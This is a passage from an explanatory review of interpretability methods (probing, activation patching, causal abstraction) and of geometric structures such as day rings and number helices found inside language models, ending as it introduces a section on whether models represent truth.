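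*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated amnesic probing with two removal methods that change the representation less than INLP does. Mean projection removes the directions along which the average vectors for different labels differ. LEACE makes the smallest change that stops every linear probe from predicting the property. Unlike INLP, both passed the information controls in two settings.

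Researchers can also remove individual units. In four image classifiers, *Much Easier Said Than Done* removed the units that linear probes had identified as most selective for a category. This did little or no damage, which is not surprising in a distributed code, because other units can carry the same information. A unit's selectivity and average activity together predicted the damage better than selectivity alone.

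### Swapping activations between inputs

Removal may leave the network with activations unlike any it normally produces. Activation patching avoids part of this problem by using activations from another input. The researcher runs the network on a source input and saves its activations at some layer. She then runs it on a target input, replaces part of the target's activations with the same part from the source, and runs the remaining layers. If the answer moves towards the one for the source, the replaced part affects the answer.

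In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared patching with linear probes in a vision transformer that they had fine-tuned to count black shapes. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and gives each patch its own activation vector in every layer. An extra vector, the CLS token, collects information from the patches, and the network computes its final answer from that vector. The network counted up to ten shapes with 100 per cent accuracy.

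In the simplest test, one image contained a square and a rectangle, and the other contained only the square. Copying the rectangle's activations into the one-shape image changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. Surprisingly, copying the square's activations also changed the answer in the middle layers, even though the square was in both images. Copying them from the two-shape image into the one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying them the other way changed it from 2 to 1. The square's activations must therefore have contained information about the rest of the image.

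Linear probes read the total count poorly from the vectors of shapes in those middle layers. In the final layers, the probes were over 90 per cent accurate, but swapping the same vectors no longer affected the answer. Probes could also read the count from the CLS token with about 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping the token changed the answer only near the end of the network.

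The network's design explains part of this. After the last attention step, patches can't pass information to the CLS token, so a patch's vector can't affect the output, just like the unit with an output weight of zero. For the middle layers, Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the CLS token is still receiving information from the patches, which overrides what the swap put in it.

In the middle-layer result, the network used information that was present in the square's vectors. If those vectors had been identical in the two images, swapping them could not have changed anything. The probes had to predict the exact count, from 1 to 10, but the swapped vectors seem to have carried only a rough count. In an image with three shapes, Huang and Chang deleted two squares and then restored the remaining rectangle's original activations. The answer rose from 1 to 2 but never to 3. They saw the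 same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, all with a single trained network. A non-linear probe might also have decoded more from these vectors than a linear one did.

An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. Suppose two units both carry 1 for a question and −1 for a statement, and the next layer answers "question" if either is above zero. Setting one of them to zero changes no answers, because the other still determines the answer. A researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network uses neither.

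### Black and white, or mine and yours

The Othello research, where a decoder's success depended on how the researchers described the property, also included interventions. In Othello, players take turns placing discs that are black on one side and white on the other, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves. They gave it no board or rules, but it learned to predict legal moves.

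Linear probes did badly at recovering the colour of the disc on each square, while probes with a hidden layer did well. To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the hidden-layer probe decoded a chosen disc as the opposite colour. The model then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that could not arise in a real game, so the model can't simply have been reproducing games from its training data.

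Nanda and colleagues found a linear code for "mine" and "yours", although earlier results had suggested that the model represented the board non-linearly. The probe results depended on the choice of positions as well as labels. If the researchers had used only positions with Black to move, "mine" would always have meant black, and a linear probe would have read the colours just as well.

Nanda and colleagues also intervened along their linear probes' directions, and the model's predicted moves changed as the edited board required. A single edit of this kind cannot show whether the model uses ownership or colour, because with Black to move, turning a disc from "yours" to "mine" is the same as turning it from white to black. Distinguishing them requires adding the same vector on both players' turns. A "mine" vector should make a disc black when Black is to move and white when White is, whereas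 a fixed colour direction would produce the same colour both times.

Researchers have since tested how much of the board such models track. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the board's layout. Vafa and colleagues were more sceptical in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They took networks trained on Othello moves and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructions often had discs wrong but allowed the same next moves as the true board, which suggests that the networks group together positions with the same legal moves. The earlier interventions don't rule this out, because they measured only whether the predicted moves changed.

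### Information, use and misrepresentation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) combines probing and intervention in three criteria. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for different theories of representation and does not claim they define representation.

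A successful probe is enough to establish that a representation carries information about a property. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers can intervene to make it less available to the later layers while leaving everything else unchanged. If the network then does its task worse, it was using the information. Nobody knows how the later layers decode the property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. The intervention must make the predictions of every successful and plausible probe for the property less certain, while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged.

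For *misrepresentation*, Harding imagines that BERT wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that BERT has treated "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we would change the activation so that the plausible probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then accepts the sentence, the original activation misrepresented the word. This test is stricter than checking whether a probe gives the wrong answer, since the probe itself could be at fault.

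The criteria are clear, but the conditions on the intervention may be impossible to satisfy. In the two-unit network with correlated properties, one probe for the weekend reads only the second unit and is right 80 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent counts as success, the intervention has to change the second unit to make this probe less certain. But a probe for questions also reads that unit, so the intervention has to leave it unchanged. No intervention can do both. Harding acknowledges that the second requirement is demanding and expects researchers to relax it in practice.

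The definition also depends on which probes are plausible. If the later layers are linear, the probes should be linear too, but otherwise Harding leaves the choice largely open. The definition of use therefore raises the earlier question of how strong a probe may be. Philosophers who favour resemblance also require that a network exploit a structural correspondence, and these criteria do not test for this because they do not cover relations among activations.

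### Learning where to intervene

Swapping a whole activation vector shows that something in it matters, but not what it is. To test a particular property, researchers need to swap only the part of the vector that carries it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns where that part is by comparing the network with a proposed algorithm.

Suppose a network receives two pairs of objects and must output true if both pairs match or both differ, and false otherwise. One possible algorithm first computes whether the left pair matches and stores the result as a variable v. It then compares v with the result for the right pair. DAS uses the following procedure to test whether a layer of the network contains v.

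1. Choose a base input, such as AA and BC. The left pair matches and the right pair does not, so the answer is "no".
2. Choose a source input, such as DE and FF, whose left pair does not match.
3. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give v the value it has for the source. Now both pairs count as different, so the answer becomes "yes".
4. Run the network on both inputs and apply the same rotation to their activation vectors at the chosen layer. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the source, rotate the result back, and let the later layers finish.
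5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs, adjusting the rotation by gradient descent so that the network's answers match the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Researchers then test the rotation on new pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network gives the algorithm's answer. If this accuracy is high, they call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that changes to the algorithm's variables have the same effects as the corresponding changes inside the network.

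DAS succeeds only if swapping the coordinates changes the network's output in the right way, whereas a probe learns to predict v directly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that, for the task with two pairs, researchers could not match v to any set of individual units but could reveal it with a rotation, as we should expect from a distributed code.

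### Any network, any algorithm

A rotation is a very limited kind of alignment map. A more general map could be any invertible function, linear or not, that turns activations into new coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow all such maps, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs it. The theorem covers swaps between activations that come from real inputs, the kind DAS uses, and makes five assumptions:

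- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- For each possible output, every layer has some activation that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The reason is roughly that each input has its own activation vector, so an unrestricted map can identify the exact base and source inputs. Swapping their new coordinates usually gives a combination that no real input produces. The map is in effect a lookup table, because it can turn this combination into whatever activation vector makes the later layers give the answer the algorithm requires. Newman's objection to resemblance is much the same, since a researcher who is allowed to define the mapping afterwards can always find a match.

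Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, then chooses the other name. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and the map was an invertible neural network with up to eight layers.

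With this non-linear map, interchange accuracy reached 100 per cent even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. The map must have performed the computation that the algorithm attributes to the model. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Linear maps approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance during training.

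This leaves researchers with what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but with more powerful maps, a high score may reflect the map more than the network. Many researchers turned to interventions partly to escape the same problem in the argument over probe complexity.

To restrict the maps further, *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends assigning separate parts of the network to each variable, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and changing several variables at once. It acknowledges that these measures reduce the problem of contrived maps but don't eliminate it.

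### False alignments with linear maps

Restricting the map to rotations does not make it safe either. Suppose a researcher believes that the same two-unit network uses the day to decide whether a sentence is a question. Her base inputs are weekday statements, with activations (−2, −1). She rotates the axes by 45 degrees and swaps only the coordinate along the diagonal, which mixes the two units equally.

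If the source is another weekday statement, the swap changes nothing, and the network still answers "statement". If the source is a weekend statement, with activations (2, −1), the swap moves the base vector to (0, 1), and the network answers "question". The answer follows the source's day every time, as her hypothesis predicts, even though the network never uses the day. The first unit only makes the rotated coordinate differ between weekday and weekend sources, and the answer changes because the swap also changes the second unit.

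Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found such alignments in real language models in *Parasite Features*. They proved that an invertible linear map can link any direction that separates inputs by one property to any direction that controls an output, provided the separation is clear enough. Rotations can do the same under stricter conditions. In Pythia-1B, they trained a map that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural. English has no such rule, and the model does not follow one. The map was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of only two coordinates.

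Nobody would propose that rule seriously, but another of their cases involves a plausible hypothesis. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a language model might do something similar. Rotations had failed to find a variable for the carried one in Llama-3.1-8B. The slightly more flexible map found one whose swaps changed the tens digit as predicted. The researchers then deleted the two dimensions that the map had found. The model's accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, and deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1. So the model hardly needed these dimensions to add, although changing them could control its answer. (Other parts of the model may have compensated for the deletion, as *Parasite Features* acknowledges.)

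The geometry gave further evidence. Inputs with and without a carry differed along one direction, while the output changed along a perpendicular one. With real subject-verb agreement, however, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. This suggests testing any learned alignment by checking whether ordinary inputs already differ along the direction that changes the output.

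### Does generalization remove the need for an assumption?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it makes causal abstraction pointless. They hold that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, whenever a suitable map exists, because the map lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But a true claim that a network implements an algorithm may not explain much. A good explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training.

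They give the example of a child who can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If she has learned to judge sameness in general, she should also manage with arrows in place of faces. An alignment that works only for the inputs used to find it does not support such predictions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues' own results fit this reply well, since their map had low accuracy when they trained and tested it on different sets of names. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would do on altered versions of a task.

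The reply works well against maps that act as lookup tables, but less well against false linear alignments. The rotation in the two-unit network works for every new weekday statement, because the first unit always reveals the day of the source. The alignments in *Parasite Features* also worked on held-out inputs. We can still reject the hypothesis about weekends by running the network normally, since it does not classify weekend statements as questions. That check doesn't help with addition, because the model and an algorithm that carries the one both give the right sums. Only the deletion test and the geometry counted against the addition alignment.

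Geiger and colleagues also raise a problem for Harding's third criterion. Suppose a network follows the sameness algorithm except that it treats one pair of different shapes as identical. We would like to say that it misrepresents that pair, but an algorithm with that exception built in matches the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network makes no mistake. To count the exception as a misrepresentation, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits slightly worse, and interchange accuracy alone gives no reason to do that.

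To show that a network uses a particular property, a causal test needs an assumption about the property's format. INLP assumes that the property lies along linear directions, Harding's test needs a set of plausible probes, and DAS needs a permitted class of maps. Swapping whole activation vectors requires no such assumption, but it doesn't show which of the many properties in a vector affected the output.

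Experiments can challenge the assumption of linearity. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences and found that the networks stored a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's size. Linear maps can't separate the positions in such a code. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. This is some support for starting with linear maps, but most of the studies they cite looked only for linear variables and so were unlikely to find any other kind.

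## Structures found inside language models

Researchers have found maps, rings, helices and other curves in the activations of trained language models, though nobody designs the models to contain them. These structures often match the world closely. Fewer studies include an intervention, and very few test whether a model uses the relations among its states or only distinguishes the states from one another.

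### Colour words

Psychologists have measured how alike different colours look to people, which makes colour a good test of resemblance. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models trained only on text. They took the models' vectors for 18 common colour words from sentences such as "the skirt is red", averaged each word's vectors over many objects, and compared the results with CIELAB, a colour space in which distances match the differences people see.

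At its best layer, BERT's ranking of the pairs of colours by similarity had a rank correlation of 0.24 with CIELAB's, and ELECTRA's had 0.23. A correlation of 0.24 means that, given two pairs of colours, the rankings agree about which pair is more alike roughly 62 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The agreement came mainly from broad groups, with violet near purple and pink but far from olive and grey, and not from the order within each group. (One layer of RoBERTa reached 0.33 when it received colour words without a sentence, but scores in that setting varied widely between layers.)

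Abdou and colleagues conclude that BERT captures colour space markedly better than simpler methods. On this measure, though, BERT hardly beats fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector and scored 0.23. Even a count of the words within three places of each colour term scored 0.17.

A second test looks more impressive but is weaker evidence of resemblance. Fifty-one people had named each of 330 colour samples, and the researchers gave each sample the average of the vectors for the names people used. A linear map from these averages to CIELAB explained about three quarters of the variance, even after subtracting its score on shuffled colours. But a map could probably do well even if the 18 words had arbitrary vectors, as long as none was a weighted sum of the others. It could send each word's vector to the typical colour with that name, and a sample that some people called blue and others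 green would land between those two colours. The ordering would then come from how people named the samples. This may explain why the word counts scored at least 0.70 here, close to BERT's 0.76.

The study compared geometries and did not test whether the models use them.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fed names of places, people and works into Llama-2 models that Meta had already trained. They then fitted linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude or each item's date. These are the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters:

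| Data | Variance explained, linear probe | Variance explained, non-linear probe | Error, region or period in training | Error, region or period held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
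| News headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for a place is the share of other places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own predicted position is. Random guessing gives an average error of 0.5. Non-linear probes did little better than linear ones, and sometimes worse.

A linear probe could score well even if the model contained no map. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model might have only a separate direction for each country. The probe could then predict latitude by weighting each country's direction by that country's latitude. The map would be in the probe's weights, just as the reader of code C has to supply the order of the week.

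To test whether the model itself encodes relative position or only has a separate direction for each country, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on data that left out one country, state, borough or period at a time. If the model had only country directions, a probe trained without France would have no weight for France's direction and would put every French town at the same default point. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, though not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself encodes relative position. A probe would also put French towns roughly where they belong if the model had a direction for "Europe" as well as one for each country. Holding out a decade or a century barely raised the error, so the evidence for an ordered code is stronger for dates than for places.

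The researchers also intervened on a single unit in the smallest model, Llama-2-7B. The unit's activation correlated with release dates at 0.77. They gave the model a sentence to complete, saying that a given song, film or book "was written in 19", and fixing the unit at different values changed the predicted decade for all three works. When they set the unit to zero on Wikipedia text, the ten predictions that worsened most included two dates but were mostly titles and names. The unit therefore has some effect on predicted dates, but one unit and three works are weak evidence that the model uses a whole timeline.

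*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) returned to the release dates in Llama-2-7B with a more flexible method, which looks for functions of the year that a linear probe can predict well, rather than predicting the year itself. It found several such functions, which together trace a curve through activation space, whereas a straight timeline would need only one.

### Rings for days and months

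*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* found rings for the days and months by grouping directions from sparse autoencoders. It also defines a feature as needing more than one dimension when no rotation can split it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Code C fails this test because only one of its coordinates is active at a time. Code A, the circle in calendar order, passes. Code B, the scrambled circle, also passes because the test depends only on which points occur, not on which days they stand for.

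The interventions used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. The researchers fitted a plane in which the days formed a circle, moved the activation vector for "Monday" to another day's point in that plane, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping the whole activation vector.

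So the models take the starting day from the plane. That doesn't show that they use the circle's order, because a later layer that looked up a separate answer for each of the seven points would respond the same way. The researchers also moved the state to points inside and outside the circle and found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle, but so would the answer from a lookup that treats each point as the nearest day. Researchers have examined the calculation itself in Llama-3.1-8B and found ordinary addition and no rotation.

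Gupta and colleagues tested whether positions between the days mean anything in that model. If the ring were a continuous timeline, moving Wednesday's state halfway towards Thursday should make the model predict a later hour for "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This shifted the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the state the same distance in a direction outside the ring made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, so the model does represent the time of day, but not in the ring.

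When prompts left the day uncertain, as in "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the model's state stayed in line with one of the two days and moved 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre of the ring. It did not move to a point between the days either, as it might have if such points meant that the day was uncertain.

### Helices for numbers

The evidence that a model computes with a geometric structure is better for numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add two numbers below 100. They modelled the activation vector for a number a as

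h(a) ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …],

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a fitted matrix. The first entry grows steadily with the number, while each pair goes round a circle once every T numbers. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, and here four circles share the line.

Angles make addition simple. To add 27 and 64, start with the circle of period 10. The numbers sit 7 and 4 steps round it, which makes 11 steps, or one full turn and one step, so the last digit is 1. On the circle of period 100, 27 and 64 steps make 91. Adding angles requires multiplying coordinates, since

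cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

so a purely linear layer could not do it for every pair of numbers.

The researchers replaced GPT-J's state for the first number with the fitted helix and measured how much this raised the score of the right answer. The helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the full original state and 6.13 for the same number of principal components. A curve built from powers of that number, with no circles, raised it by only 3.09. Removing the helix's dimensions damaged addition about as much as removing the whole state. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, which answers the objection that the formula could fit anything.

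At the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the state closely followed the helix for the sum. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two numbers' helices to that position, and layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for the sum. This is the best evidence in these studies that a model uses a correspondence, because one procedure based on angles would give the right answer for thousands of pairs. The evidence is not conclusive, because many units that each apply a rule of thumb to a limited range of inputs could also turn two helices into a third. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite a rival 2024 study that found such rules in individual neurons.

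The helix also fitted some other tasks less well. For dividing by five and discarding the remainder, it raised the correct answer's score by 4.55, compared with 5.24 for the principal components. For multiplying by 1.5, the increases were 5.16 and 6.65. The models may therefore also represent numbers in ways the formula leaves out.

It is also unclear whether the helix resembles quantities or the way people write them. If all four circles had a radius of 1 and we ignored the line, the squared distance from 27 to 37 would be 0.38, but from 27 to 28 it would be 5.77, so distance would reflect last digits much better than size. The effect is weaker in GPT-J, where the circles with longer periods are larger. The period of two captures evenness, which is a property of the number itself, but the period of ten presumably reflects decimal notation.

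### A curve for line length

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in fixed-width text. The model represented the number of characters since the last line break as a position along a curve that took up only about six dimensions. Attention heads compared this position with the width of earlier lines. When the researchers altered the represented count, the model predicted line breaks at different points.

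A curve is useful for a reader that can make only linear cuts. If the counts lay on a straight line, one cut could separate counts above 40 from the rest, but no single cut could isolate those between 40 and 45. On a suitable curve, one cut can isolate a short stretch, just as one cut isolates the weekend in code A. Code C would also allow this, but it would need a separate dimension for every count. The curve uses fewer dimensions and keeps similar counts close together.

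### Word associations and concept hierarchies

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, compared Llama models with a survey in which 1,750 people rated words on scales such as "soft" to "hard". They built a direction for each of 32 scales by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposites, and measured how far each of 360 words lay along it. The correlation between these positions and people's ratings ranged from about 0.3 to more than 0.8 across the scales.

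The angles between the directions also matched the survey. If people tended to rate the same words as both beautiful and soft, the model's directions for those qualities were similar. Kozlowski and Boutyline then steered a word along one direction and asked the model to rate it on the other scales. The other ratings changed more when the angle between the two directions was smaller. Steering "piano" towards "beautiful", for example, would make the model more likely to call it soft.

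This experiment intervenes on a relation between representations, which most of the other studies don't do. If the model judges softness by a weighted sum w · h, adding a vector f to h changes the judgement by w · f, which depends on the angle between w and f. The result suggests that the model's judgements use something close to the measured directions. The side effects were much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model, but so were the intended effects. The geometry resembles human associations rather than how the properties are related in the world, since beautiful things aren't generally softer than ugly ones.

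*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, from March 2026, looks for hierarchies such as the one that places eagles among birds. It treats a concept as both a set of things and the set of attributes they share. Suppose each attribute m has a direction d and a threshold τ, so that a linear cut separates the things that have it from those that don't. A concept defined by a set of attributes Y then occupies the region

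R(Y) = all vectors v for which v · d ≥ τ for every attribute in Y.

If birds have feathers and lay eggs, and eagles also hunt, the region for eagles lies inside the region for birds, because each extra attribute can only shrink the region. Combining the attributes of two concepts gives the region where they overlap. Mathematicians call the resulting system of more and less general concepts a lattice. The regions have a kind of resemblance to the concepts because they are related in the same way, and this resemblance depends only on attributes that can be linearly decoded.

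The paper proves that such a lattice exists whenever attributes have directions and thresholds. But every table of things and attributes has a concept lattice, even a table filled in at random, so the theorem holds for arbitrary vectors. Evidence about a model has to come from comparing its lattice with a known one. For this comparison, the paper took words for animals, plants, food, events and cognition from WordNet, a database of which things are kinds of which others. It reports that model embeddings recover both the attributes and the hierarchy.

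GPT-4o supplied the list of attributes and labeled which words had them, so the match on attributes may partly reflect agreement between two language models. The WordNet hierarchy is a more independent standard. Neither comparison involves intervening on a model, so they provide evidence about how its representations are arranged, but not about whether the model uses that arrangement.

### How text could produce a ring

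Karkada and colleagues (2026) and Prieto and colleagues (2026), both cited by Gupta and colleagues, found that regularities in the training data can produce these shapes. The days of the week are one example.

Suppose a model learns vectors whose dot products reflect how similarly people use each pair of day names. A day scores 1 with itself, 0.5 with days one step away, 0.2 with days two steps away and 0.1 with days three steps away. These numbers are invented, but all that matters is that the score depends only on how far apart the days are and falls with distance. Once we subtract the average vector, the days form a ring in calendar order along the two directions with the most variance. In this example, those directions account for 62 per cent of the variance. The rest comes from two other rings, which the days go round two and three times over the course of a week.

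This calculation has no term for time. If people instead used the names of days three steps apart most similarly, the same calculation could produce a ring with those days as neighbours. A ring in calendar order is therefore evidence that the order of the week affected how people write, which connects the ring to the week indirectly, through the text.

### Decodable positions without a coherent map

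A model can perform well, and a probe can decode the right property from its states, even if those states do not form a coherent picture of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on the turns in New York taxi journeys. The models nearly always proposed valid turns, and probes could decode the taxi's position. But the models' routes implied an incoherent street map, with streets that could not exist.

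"Two days after Monday" and "five days after Friday" both give Wednesday, and a probe might decode Wednesday from a language model's state in both cases. But the two states could still differ in directions that the probe ignores. If the model then gave Thursday as the next day in one case and Tuesday in the other, no single calendar would describe its behaviour. A probe score averaged over ordinary examples will not reveal this fault, so a researcher has to use different prompts that lead to the same day and check that the model continues in the same way.

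Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, show that a network's output does not determine its internal organization either. They compared small networks that draw the same image. Some came from an open-ended process in which people repeatedly chose images they liked, and others were conventionally trained to reproduce the finished image. In a skull-drawing network from the open-ended process, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth. Similar changes to the conventionally trained network distorted the picture in less meaningful ways. The result is a reason for caution when inferring a network's structure from its performance. It is not evidence that language models are disordered, because the networks studied are far smaller and learned differently.

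### Is the correspondence with the world or with text?

A language model trained only on text has no direct contact with cities or days of the week. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams asks whether the model's internal structures can still represent such things. He argues that this depends on whether the model exploits the correspondence between those structures and the world.

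Williams describes two ways a correspondence with the world could fail to matter. It may be a coincidence, as if the distances between states in a frog's brain happened to match those between asteroids in a distant galaxy. It may also be inherited from another correspondence. For example, a model's colour vectors could match the way people use colour words, and that usage could match colour space. If the match with usage explains everything the model does, its match with colour space is a side effect.

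To rule these out, researchers need to show that later processing is sensitive to the relations among the states, and that the model's success depends on how well those relations match the world. According to Williams, what counts as success depends on training. Training on next-word prediction rewards probable text, whether or not it is true. Further training on human ratings can reward answers for being correct. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people had heard, a model that answered "Warsaw" would still match what people write, even though its answer would be false.

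He suggests adjusting a model's geometry to match either the facts or the statistics of text more closely, and seeing which change helps more. This requires cases where the facts and the statistics differ. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, Canberra. Matching the facts could help more even in a model trained only to predict text, if the model computed the facts as a step towards predicting what people would write.

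Several language models arrange their internal states for months and days in rings that follow calendar order. This is not a coincidence, since twelve months can form a ring in nearly 20 million orders. A ring can get its content from resembling the calendar only if the model uses that resemblance. This doesn't seem to happen, since Llama-3.1-8B does not use the rings' order to count forward. The states in a ring may still represent the days because of the information they carry.

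The second half of Williams's test is also hard to apply to the week. The seven-day cycle is a convention that people maintain partly by using the names in order, so it is hard to find a case where usage and the facts differ.

Dates are more promising, because a song came out in a particular year whatever people write about it. Order also appears to matter more to the code, since probes handled missing decades well. But the intervention on one unit changed only the predicted decade. It did not compare true dates with those that are common in text. A better experiment could use songs that most writers associate with a later cover version, and test whether moving their states towards the original date or the cover's date improved the model's predictions. Because Gurnee and Tegmark used base versions of Llama-2, which had no training on human ratings, Williams's standard of success would be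 the probable next word and not the true year. (Williams describes them as having trained the language models themselves on places and dates, but they trained only the probes.)

In the closest existing experiment, which Williams reports, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained probes for latitude and longitude on two other language models. They then pushed the models' states away from each city's correct coordinates, which made the models much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the states towards the correct coordinates helped slightly. This is good evidence that something along the probes' directions affects the models' answers. But the experiment did not include the comparison with text statistics that Williams wants. Moving Tokyo's state away from its coordinates may also move it away from the words that usually accompany "Tokyo".

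The character count of a line avoids most of this difficulty. It is a property of the text itself, and the right place for a line break depends on it, so a model that uses the curve succeeds because the curve matches the count. This example doesn't help settle whether such models represent anything beyond text.

### Why agreement between models is not enough

If many different models arrive at the same geometry, a natural explanation seems to be that they are all learning about the same world. Huh and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2024, even for models that learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text, and called it the Platonic representation hypothesis.

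Their theoretical argument, as *Representational Convergence is not One Thing*, an online essay, explains it, starts from a measure of how often two things occur together compared with chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))].

Models trained to give matching items similar vectors tend, under certain assumptions, to learn vectors whose dot products equal the items' pointwise mutual information plus a constant. Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two items occur together than they would by chance. If images and captions both record the world without losing anything, the same events occur together in each, so an image model and a text model should learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues also found that items' nearest neighbours overlapped more between stronger vision and language models.

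Critics have mainly questioned the measurements. The essay reports that *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with far more items. The score for matching nearest neighbours fell from about 0.135 with 1,024 items to about 0.001 with 15 million. In a small collection, two models may match a picture of a guitar to the same neighbour because only one other picture shows a guitar. A large collection contains many pictures of guitars, and the models match it to different ones. Agreement between models of the same kind stayed stable, so the measure itself still worked.

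The fall from 0.135 to 0.001 is less damaging than it looks, because chance agreement also falls, from about one in a thousand in the small collection to one in 15 million in the large one. The score is therefore around 140 times chance in the small collection and around 15,000 times chance in the large one. The models still have a good deal of structure in common, but they don't agree on exactly which items are most alike, as they would if they shared a single geometry.

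*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes another criticism, by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, that larger models can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. After correcting for this, the critics found much weaker evidence that models converge on the same overall geometry, but agreement about local neighbourhoods remained. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that models share some neighbourhood structure than the claim that they are approaching one common arrangement.

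Even perfect agreement between models would not show that their representations resemble the world. The theoretical argument is that models converge on what occurs together in their data, and this extends to the world only if the data record it faithfully. Captions don't, because people are more likely to mention that a sheep is black than that it is white, which readers expect. One picture also fits many captions, and Koepke and colleagues found that agreement fell further when they allowed for this.

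Models also share training data and methods, so they can share mistakes. If they all learned from text that usually pairs Australia with Sydney, they might all relate the two names in the same way as other countries and their capitals. Comparing the models with one another would miss this error because they would agree perfectly, but comparing them with an atlas would reveal it.

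## A worked case: do language models represent truth?

Text often mentions Australia and Sydney together, but the statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false. If a language model internally marks statements as true or false, researchers could read the mark instead of relying on what the model writes, and might detect when it writes something it has marked as false.

The two truth values don't form a pattern like the ring of weekdays, so any two distinct regions of activation space could stand for "true" and "false". Any resemblance would have to be in the relations among statements. For example, a statement and its negation should be represented as having opposite truth values.

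### Probing for truth with and without labels

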